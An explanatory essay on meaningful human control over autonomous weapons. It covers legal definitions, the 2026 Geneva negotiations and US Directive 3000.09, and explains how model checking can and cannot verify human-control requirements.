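# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and unmanned systems, and what model checking can show about it

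## Autonomous weapons, human control and model checking: the background

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep substantive control over the use of force, above all when a weapon can find and attack targets by itself. Campaigners popularized the phrase in 2013, and diplomats, soldiers and philosophers have argued ever since about what it requires. Model checking is a computer science technique that automatically searches everything a model of a system can do for breaches of a stated rule. It is relevant to human control because software now steers many unmanned aircraft and vessels, and engineers can sometimes prove that a model of this software never takes a forbidden action. How much such a proof contributes to human control depends on what control consists of and what exactly the proof covers.

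### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The US Department of Defense (DoD) uses almost these words in its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) chose much the same wording as a working definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, and noted that no internationally agreed definition existed.

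The mechanism can be crude and doesn't require artificial intelligence; the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised description of a type of target, and strikes if they match. This matters for human control because the surroundings trigger the strike. As Boulanin and colleagues point out, the person who activated the weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or where, or when. That person makes the decision at activation rather than at the time of the strike, based on assumptions about what will still be true when the strike comes.

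An unmanned system is an aircraft, vessel or vehicle with no crew aboard. It may be armed or unarmed, and an operator may steer it remotely or let it steer itself. The Reaper, an armed drone that British crews flew over Afghanistan, is unmanned but is not an autonomous weapon. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) reproduces a 2012 answer in which the British government told Parliament that every use of the Reaper's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. An unarmed submarine that surveys the seabed for days without anyone controlling it has much more autonomy than a Reaper, but it is not a weapon. An armed vessel whose only autonomy is in navigation would not meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon either, because the definition depends on who or what selects the target and applies the force.

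The Harpy belongs in both categories. It is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile, which circles over an area until its seeker detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), advertises it as "fully autonomous". That is sales language, but it fits, because by IAI's own description a crew can launch the weapon without knowing where the target is. The US DoD calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts as a specific group, but a general class, such as a model of tank, does not. A crew that sends a Harpy after any enemy radar that switches on has chosen only a class, so a Harpy used this way is not semi-autonomous under the DoD definition.

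Autonomous weapons can also be mounted on crewed platforms. Many warships with crews of several hundred carry close-in guns that detect incoming missiles and shoot at them without a command for each shot. Whether a platform is unmanned is therefore a separate question from whether its weapons are autonomous, and an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

### In, on and out of the loop

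A common shorthand sorts weapons by a person's role in finding a target and firing at it. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban, gives the usual definitions. With a human in the loop, a robotic weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both with no human input or interaction. A Reaper has its crew in the loop, a ship's anti-missile gun usually has an operator on the loop, and a Harpy has no human in the loop once it is in the air and searching for a target.

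These labels record where a person stands, but not what that person knows, how much time they have, or whether they can realistically refuse. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for the Washington think tank CNAS, describe a person in a room who has orders to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon. This person is in the loop, since nothing fires without the button, but controls nothing that matters. Supervision can also give a person little control. Human Rights Watch quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer and proponent of autonomous weapons, as saying that oversight fails if the operator is "merely a rubber stamp", and it classes some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision is so limited.

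The labels can also understate human control. Operators cannot recall a fire-and-forget missile after launch, but Horowitz and Scharre regard such missiles as under effective control because trained operators understand how they behave and what their limits are. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers for information about the target, but still weighs that information against everything else about the situation, which the person with the light bulb cannot do. The label for a single weapon may also change with the step under discussion, since a crew commands the launch of a Harpy but no one commands its dive.

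### What the law asks of an attack

Three rules on attacks in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule on precautions requires those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to take constant care to spare civilians. This includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, limit incidental harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

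All three depend on facts that change. A civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective while it serves that purpose, and may be a civilian object again the next morning. With an ordinary weapon, the attacker can judge such facts for a particular target at a particular time. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge them when activating it, before the targets are known. The ICRC concludes that commanders must make sure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for every change they can reasonably foresee. It adds that this is feasible only under strict limits on targets, area and duration. A computer scientist would recognise the form of this duty, because it covers every course that events might take, whereas a test samples only a few.

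Lawyers disagree about whether good outcomes are enough. Boulanin and colleagues set out two readings of the law. On the first, the law concerns only effects, and a military may use any mixture of people and machines so long as the effects are lawful. On the second, the law also requires people to do the evaluating. A proof that a machine never causes an unlawful effect would settle the legal question on the first reading, if anyone could produce one. On the second, no proof about a machine's behaviour can replace human judgement. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine process, though machines may carry out technical tasks along the way.

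### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of a dispute over British policy. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence wrote in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law and satisfied the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when its forces may use force. But in March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty article requiring states to review new weapons, hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that April. It announced its reply to the British position at the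 same time, in *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

The reply was that "human control" alone excludes nothing, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a weapon that does everything else by itself. Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and named three requirements. The people responsible must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a given object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

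By 2016 the phrase "meaningful human control" was in common use in Geneva, where states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates there, Roff and Moyes (2016) traced the phrase to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without cognitive clarity or awareness, does not exercise substantive control. These premises rule out the two extremes but don't establish how much control between them is enough. Roff and Moyes treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a placeholder for a definition that is still needed. They propose requiring predictable, reliable and transparent technology,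 accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability to a certain standard.

It is also unclear what humans are supposed to control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to drop Article 36's words "over individual attacks", so that the control could equally be over a whole weapon system or its critical functions. A general who approves a weapon for service has some control over the system but none over a strike it makes two years later. Roff and Moyes require control over individual attacks, and infer that an autonomous weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. They concede that the law does not fix how large an attack may be. An attack could include several targets, and a military could satisfy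 the requirement without meaningful human control by treating operations across a wide region and a long period as a single attack.

The best-known complaint about the phrase comes from Horowitz and Scharre, who feared that without a clear definition it would be "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and would lead to flawed policy if negotiators built on it. They looked at how armed forces already use weapons, and extracted three components:

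1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Design, testing and training together give the operators effective control over the weapon.

Horowitz and Scharre used this method to answer another group of campaigners, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which had asked that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. They replied that commanders have lacked such awareness at least since the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be recalled. A standard that nearly every weapon in history fails cannot identify what is new about autonomy. This is a good objection to that particular standard, but it is weaker as a general rule because long use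 does not make a practice acceptable. Armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states banned them in 1997.

The component about design and testing is clearly engineering work, as are the predictability and reliability on Roff and Moyes's list, but informed decisions and accountability are not obviously so. Roff and Moyes left open how far aspects of human control can be built into the technology itself, and model checking is one of the more exact tools for finding out.

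### How model checking works

Formal verification uses mathematics and logic to assess what a system does. According to *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013), its most common form is to check every behaviour of a system against a logical specification. A model checker does this automatically.

The model has two variables, the door (open or closed) and the lock (locked or unlocked). A state gives each variable a value, so this model has four states. A transition is a step from one state to another that the model permits. Suppose the door starts closed and unlocked. It can swing only while the lock is unlocked, the key can turn at any time, and each step is one swing or one turn of the key. A run is an endless sequence of states, each reached from the one before by a transition.

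The designer wants the door never to be open and locked at once, since a protruding bolt would hit the frame. This is the property. The model checker begins at the starting state and works out every state that one step can reach. A swing leads to open and unlocked, and a turn of the key leads to closed and locked. Neither breaks the property, so the search goes on to the states that follow them. From open and unlocked, a turn of the key leads to open and locked, which does break it. The checker stops and prints the run that led there:

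closed and unlocked → open and unlocked → open and locked

That run is a counterexample. Engineers often value it more than a verdict of "correct", because it lays out the fault step by step.

Now the designer changes the lock so that the key turns only while the door is closed, and runs the search again. The starting state leads to open and unlocked, and to closed and locked. The only step from each of these leads back to the start. With no states left to explore, the search ends with three reachable states, none of which breaks the property. This proves that the property holds for runs of any length, since even a run of a billion steps can only revisit those three states. Testing a real door a billion times would not give the same assurance, because the next trial might still fail.

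Many properties concern the order of events as well as single states. Engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "if". The table shows the four used most. In it, *p* and *q* are any statements about a state, and the verdicts apply to the door with the improved lock.

| Operator | When it is true at a given point of a run | Example | Verdict |
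|---|---|---|---|
| always *p* | *p* holds now and in every later state | Always: the door is not both open and locked | Proved |
| eventually *p* | *p* holds now or in some later state | Eventually: the door is open | Refuted |
| next *p* | *p* holds one step later | Always: if the door is locked, then next it is unlocked | Proved |
| *p* until *q* | *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds in every state before that | Always: if the door is locked, it is closed until it is unlocked | Proved |

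The refuted line fails because the model allows the door to open but doesn't make anyone open it. In the counterexample, a person locks and unlocks the closed door forever. The loop has to be endless, because after any finite number of steps the door might still open at the next one. A finite run is enough to refute an "always" statement about single states, such as the rule that the door is never both open and locked.

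### The number of states

Exhaustive search takes a lot of computing time because each added yes/no variable can double the number of states. A system with *n* such variables has up to 2ⁿ states, though some combinations may be unreachable, as open and locked is for the improved door. Thirty variables give up to a little over a billion states. A checker that examined a million states a second would need about eighteen minutes to cover them all, and nearly thirty-six years to do the same for fifty variables. Computer scientists call this growth the state explosion. Variables with more than two values add states even faster. An aircraft's position on a grid of a thousand by a thousand squares can multiply the number of states about as much as twenty yes/no variables can.

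Some ways of storing and skipping states raise the limit without removing it. The more important remedy is to leave detail out of the model. Fisher and colleagues observe that the part of an autonomous system that makes the high-level choices seldom uses exact sensor values, and instead responds to whether a value has crossed a threshold. A model of those choices can therefore treat fuel as "low" or "not low" and ignore the number of litres. This makes the model faster to check but less detailed.

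### The model and the machine

The table includes a proof that a locked door is always unlocked at the next step, although real doors can stay locked all night. The proof is correct for this model, in which every step is a swing of the door or a turn of the key, and a locked door permits only the key. If we add a step in which nothing happens, the property no longer holds. The "until" statement also fails, because it requires the door to be unlocked eventually, and the door may now stay locked for ever. The door still can't be open and locked at the same time. All the original proofs were sound, but some results don't apply to real doors because they depended on the model having no idle steps.

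Every proof by model checking has this limitation, and a machine can differ from its model in more ways. A programmer may write code that doesn't match the model. A sensor may report "locked" while the bolt is stuck halfway. Someone may take the door off its hinges, a transition that no one thought to include. Fisher and colleagues check the executions of the program itself, so they don't need a separate hand-made model of the software. This narrows the gap between model and machine but doesn't close the gap between the program and its surroundings. They write that a precise model of the real world is impossible, so nobody can say for certain what effect an action will have. The property being checked may also fail to express what people wanted, and proving it doesn't show that it was the right property to check.

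With weapons, the difficulty extends to the model's variables. An engineer can give a model a yes/no variable called "military objective" and prove that the system never attacks when its value is no. Model checking takes that value as given, but in the real world a person or a machine has to supply it. The ICRC maintains that deciding whether an object is a military objective requires an assessment of context and values that is hard to reduce completely to a formula.

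## The treaty standard: the elements that states agreed in Geneva in 2026

When Roff and Moyes called "meaningful" a placeholder in 2016, states had agreed on very little about what it should mean. They now have a partial answer in a report that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts text on autonomous weapons under the CCW, adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report sets out "elements of an instrument", a phrase from the group's 2023 mandate (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Under the mandate, the group had to formulate these elements "without prejudging its nature", so governments could work on the content of an instrument before deciding whether it would be a treaty. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group and revised its draft, the "rolling text", from session to session.

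The elements are not binding, but they are the most detailed account of human control over weapons that the United States, Russia, China and the states campaigning for a treaty have all accepted.

### Which weapons the elements cover

Paragraph 25 of the report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system. The international lawyer Aurel Sari reproduces and criticises it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It has four parts:

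1. The system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".
2. It has the capability to identify, select and engage a target.
3. The engagement causes loss of life.
4. No human being who operates the system intervenes.

A few hours before the adoption, in den Bosch explained for the record how the group understood this paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the loss of life. The group had considered but not adopted wordings based on a system's purpose or primary function. On this reading, the paragraph covers a Harpy, because its dive on a radar can also kill the radar's operators.

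He also clarified that a system falls outside the characterisation if the personnel behind the attack have chosen a specific group of targets in advance, such as a particular formation. The system is still covered if they have specified only a category of target and it selects which objects to strike. The US Department of Defense makes much the same distinction in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

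Sari's first objection is to the phrase "operating together". According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the group had provisionally agreed in November 2024 on an "integrated combination" of weapons and components. The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has "functionally integrated combination", and a working paper by Sari (2026) quotes a later draft with "functionally integrated technological components". The requirement of integration excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery when the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch maintained that "operating together" meant the same and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors, analysis programs and launchers, one node may find a target, another confirm it and a third strike, and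 these roles can change with the circumstances, so people may not be able to determine in advance which combination is the weapon.

He also thinks that "capable of" widens the scope considerably. Equipment that is not a weapon might count as part of one because it could feed into an autonomous attack, and states might then have to put it through the legal review required for new weapons. He presents this as a consequence that states may not have intended, not as a flaw. The capability in paragraph 25 belongs to the combination as a whole, so a lone sensor is not an autonomous weapon on any sensible reading. The uncertainty about where the combination ends is a more serious problem, and engineers would face it too, because they must decide which components belong to the system and which to its surroundings before checking a model. If the combination changes during an operation, a proof about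 the first combination doesn't automatically apply to the next.

### Control and human judgement

The following week, In den Bosch presented the adopted report to a preparatory committee. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, includes his summary of what states agreed. They require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and they specify how people exercise that control and judgement and which measures support them. They also list ways to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Other measures concern responsibility and accountability. The ICRC's delegate welcomed the affirmation that nobody can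 transfer accountability to a machine.

According to the Italian delegate, people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". The term "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the 2025 rolling text had raised the question, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, of whether people could exercise such control before the system selects and engages a target by itself. If indirect control is enough, a commander who sets the target types and the area before launch may satisfy the standard without deciding on any particular strike. In 2013, Article 36 made a stricter demand, that an operator start each individual attack by a positive action.

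Türkiye stated the permissive reading explicitly on the day of adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of use. Türkiye also understood each "must" in the text as a reminder of a state's existing duties. Other states did not have to accept this interpretation, but it shows how little a government could believe it had promised when it joined the consensus.

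### What states dropped

Three days before the adoption, the draft was more specific. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, lists the main contents of the draft's paragraph 36. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon so that a human could assess whether its use was lawful and ethical. There would be operational restrictions, such as limits on the type of target, time, space, scale and number of engagements. Only a human could change the system's target and mission parameters, and it would be possible to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Other provisions in the draft aimed to make autonomous weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

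The final version dropped several of these provisions, including traceability. In the United Nations transcript of the preparatory committee, Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Cuba all regretted the loss of predictability and reliability, which Brazil said had been in every earlier version of the rolling text. Norway also regretted the loss of the rule that a human must authorise material changes to mission and target parameters, and Ireland regretted the loss of the role of ethical perspectives and the legal review of systems after modification. Brazil added that the final version had weakened the prohibitions and did not recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

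The rule on parameters seems to have been dropped in the last hours of the talks. Türkiye was still interpreting it, as paragraph 36(d), when the Chair suspended the meeting until 7:30 that evening. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of key safeguards, including a requirement that humans review the targets an AI system selects. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, gives more of the *Post*'s account, which drew on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. According to that account, each country brought about ten lawyers to a closed session, and they rewrote the text faster than small delegations could follow. Several of the deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's 2023 directive.

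Delegates publicly confirmed that most of these provisions had been removed. The claim about who removed them rests mainly on the *Post*'s sources, although Austria also said that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Norway said more mildly that some measures "did not reach sufficient maturity in time". The United States likewise told the committee that the group needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modified systems.

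Delegates were vaguer about the limits on targets, time and area. Norway acknowledged that the elements list some basic measures for keeping control. Panama said they lacked guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice, and the ICRC concluded that the report repeats general rules without giving developers and users the operational guidance they need. No state that listed the losses mentioned these limits or the means of deactivation. If the ICRC is right, a commander still could not work out from the elements how long a weapon may search or over how large an area. France included the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations among the missing subjects. No one mentioned operator training, which Horowitz and Scharre made part of control, in the committee's discussion.

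### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants rules that would settle more of these questions in advance. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed banning systems designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and military radars. An autonomous weapon could not be used against a requisitioned civilian vehicle, which is military only through its use.

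The restriction makes the machine's task easier, because a tank doesn't quickly become a civilian object. The ban on targeting people removes the harder task of judging whether a person is a lawful target. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight no longer is one, and a sensor may not detect the change. Neither rule ensures that an attack is proportionate. If a tank is beside a hospital, someone still has to weigh the danger to the patients.

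The table sorts the requirements by what they concern. "Machine" covers what designers can build in, "user" covers what people must know, decide or answer for, and "setting" covers the targets, place and time of use.

| Requirement | Status | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Control and human judgement | Adopted | User |
| Understandable use and effects in different circumstances | Adopted | Machine, user and setting |
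| Measures against bias | Adopted | Machine |
| Human responsibility and accountability | Adopted | User |
| Predictability and reliability | Dropped | Machine, in a given setting |
| Traceability and explainability | Dropped | Machine |
| Only a human may change target and mission parameters | Dropped | Machine and user |
| Human review of targets before a strike | Dropped, according to the *Washington Post* | User |
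| Legal review after modification | Dropped | Machine |
| Limits on target type, time, space, scale and number of engagements | In the draft of 1 September | Setting |
| Means of deactivation | In the draft of 1 September | Machine and user |
| Ban on systems with unpredictable effects | ICRC proposal, not adopted | Machine, in a given setting |
| Ban on systems that target people | ICRC proposal, not adopted | Machine and setting |
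| Only military objectives by nature | ICRC proposal, not adopted | Setting |

Some of the dropped or doubtful items are the easiest to write as properties for a model checker. The rule on parameters becomes the property that the target list changes only after a human has authorised the change. A limit on time and space becomes the property that the weapon fires only inside the area and before the deadline. Such a limit concerns the setting, but software can enforce it as long as the weapon can determine its position and the time.

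Model checking can only partly verify human review. It can prove that no strike in the model comes before an approval signal, but a person who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on would also pass that test. Predictability concerns how well people can foresee what a system will do. A proof can help by ruling out some behaviour in advance, provided that the model resembles the place where the weapon will operate. The same condition applies when a proof is used to help meet the adopted duty to understand a weapon's effects "in different circumstances".

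### Whether existing law is enough

States that oppose a treaty do not dispute that the law applies to autonomous weapons. In the United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate says that international humanitarian law applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that he sees no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. He expects autonomous weapons to have large advantages in reducing harm. He calls human control an important part of complying with the law, but says states should choose its specific forms and methods for themselves. India supported more deliberation but did not want a future framework to stigmatise new technology or impede legitimate research, and it asked others to recognise that states face different security conditions. Türkiye objected even to treating the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

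Supporters of a treaty, who are in the majority, answer that states did not design the existing laws of war for automated targeting decisions, according to the legal news site Jurist. Austria wants legal clarity because it fears "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that would undermine the law. New Zealand expects a binding instrument to last, create common obligations and strengthen compliance. The ICRC also considers new rules urgent. Ireland argued that after ten years of discussion, more conceptual talks would "run counter to the needs of the moment".

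The two sides agree that the law requires something of the people who use these weapons, but disagree about who should specify what it requires. Russia would leave that to each government, which is the outcome Austria fears. The United States takes a position between them. It prefers voluntary norms, but it told the committee that states still had to elaborate how the existing rules apply to autonomous weapons. That admission supports the treaty side to some extent, because commanders and engineers can do little with general rules until somebody makes them specific. The specific rules don't necessarily have to be binding. But if every state writes its own, a manufacturer could prove that a weapon obeys one state's specification and still not know whether it obeys another's.

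Singapore shares the hope for binding rules, but it argues that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons stayed outside it. This objection has some force in a forum where the United States and Russia must agree to any outcome.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE had recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, chaired the committee responsible for the subject. In September, Peru had called for a mandate bold enough for real progress and balanced enough to win broad support. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that on 23 October Schialer proposed thirty days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven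 countries had wanted the draft in 2027. According to Jurist, they were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

European governments disagreed about the mandate in the September debate. Austria and Ireland rejected any further mandate limited to deliberation. Norway and Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would combine it with non-binding parts. France was willing either to negotiate or to look for another mandate that everyone could accept. The United Kingdom spoke of preserving the consensus and did not call for treaty negotiations.

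The conference opened on 16 November and ran past its scheduled end into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the text changed through the final night. Løvold favours a treaty, which may affect his account. A "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". The presumption was then dropped. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

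States gave the GGE a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is over. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Many states supported a treaty, but the published counts measure different things. By early September, more than seventy states had backed the GGE's elements as a basis for negotiations. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment. The difference may not matter much, because the CCW works by consensus and any one of its 128 parties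 can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

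## The United States standard: appropriate levels of human judgment

The United States joined the consensus in Geneva, but its own forces follow an older and more detailed rule that requires human judgment rather than human control. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "fielding" and "operating state" but not "appropriate" or "human judgment", so the standard's meaning has to come from the surrounding requirements.

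The department first issued the directive in November 2012. It updated some titles and references in 2017, and in 2023 it made what Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the original, calls the first major policy update. But Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported for the department that the core was unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, also saw no radical change.

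The directive excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms and mines, although the ICRC's definition includes mines. An unarmed drone that finds targets for weapons is therefore excluded, unless officials treat the drone and the weapons as one system.

### What the weapon must do

A weapon must work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt to it. It must complete its engagements within the timeframe and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

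Engineers can write the rule on time and area as a property, but somebody has to convert intentions into numbers first. Suppose a commander wants attacks to stop before a refugee convoy reaches a bridge, and enters forty minutes. If the convoy arrives after thirty, the weapon could still attack for another ten minutes, even with a proof that it stops after forty.

The property must also be worded carefully, because the ordinary "until" in temporal logic requires the awaited event to happen eventually. An engineer might write that after the deadline the weapon makes no attack until the operator gives new input. If an enemy permanently jams the radio link, the weapon holds its fire indefinitely, as the directive requires, but the model checker reports a violation because the input never arrives. Engineers avoid this by using a weaker "until" that also accepts runs in which the awaited event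 never happens.

The directive defines failure broadly, to include coding errors, malfunctions, jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The Department of Defense adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never engaging anything. Model checking has the same problem, because a model of a weapon that never fires passes every check that no forbidden attack ever occurs. A careful engineer therefore also checks that the model can reach a permitted attack.

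The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and give transparent feedback on the system's status. It should indicate which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology and its data sources must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. The directive is stricter here than the Geneva elements, from which states dropped explainability. The services must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities. These requirements help operators know what they are approving, but the directive sets no minimum time for a decision, so an operator who understands the system may still have only seconds to decide.

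### Testing and the state transition matrix

The directive requires verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. It also requires realistic tests during development and in operational conditions. These tests must include an analysis of emergent behaviour, which nobody designed and which arises from the interaction of parts. If a weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data.

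The directive's rules on software changes come close to model checking, a form of verification. After initial operational testing, testers must identify any new "operating state", meaning a new value of the variables that describe the system's status. The Department of Defense also warns that a change to the "state transition matrix" may require new operational tests of the whole system. This matrix records which operating states the system can move to from each of the others.

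A hypothetical weapon has three operating states: safe, searching and attacking. Only an operator can switch it from safe to searching. It goes from searching to attacking by itself, and after an attack it returns to safe. A software update then allows it to return to searching instead. This changes only one entry in the matrix, but a single activation can now lead to any number of attacks. If an engineer used a model checker to test whether every attack has its own activation, the checker would prove it for the old version and print a counterexample for the new one.

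The directive recommends modelling and simulation for such retests and does not mention proof. Still, a contractor who has drawn up the matrix has done part of the work of building a model. The remaining work is mostly to model the surroundings, since the matrix describes the weapon's status and not what is in front of its sensors.

### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

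Before development, they verify that the design allows appropriate judgment, keeps the weapon within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing. Before fielding, they require a completed legal review and evidence that the weapon, the training and the interface actually allow appropriate judgment. They review a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what they approved.

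Four kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage only materiel (equipment, not people)
- autonomous weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels, again under supervision and only against materiel
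- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as some forms of jamming

A warship's anti-missile gun is therefore exempt, but a Harpy in American service would need approval, and so would any autonomous weapon that targets people. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons that target people, whereas the ICRC would ban them. The exemption for defending unmanned vessels is wider than the one for crewed ships because it isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks.

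The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for human control. A weapon can find, track and prioritise targets, and propose when to fire, and still count as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets. Proposing targets to people would therefore not by itself subject software such as the Maven targeting system to the review, even if officials counted the software as part of a weapon. The general duty to allow appropriate judgment still applies, but no senior official has to check whether the operator does more than agree to the proposals.

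Little is known about how often the review takes place. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had been through the review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

In *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence bill, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) list three reporting requirements that Congress has imposed in successive years. The Pentagon must brief Congress within thirty days of any change to the directive, report annually until 2029 on approvals and deployments, and give written notice of each waiver within thirty days. The notice must be unclassified and include the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. They point out that nothing obliges the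 Pentagon to tell Congress when it extends a waiver beyond that duration.

### Why "judgment" and not "control"

The directive uses the word "judgment" deliberately. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, explains that it requires people to take part more broadly in deciding when, where, how and why the weapon is used, rather than to control it manually. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

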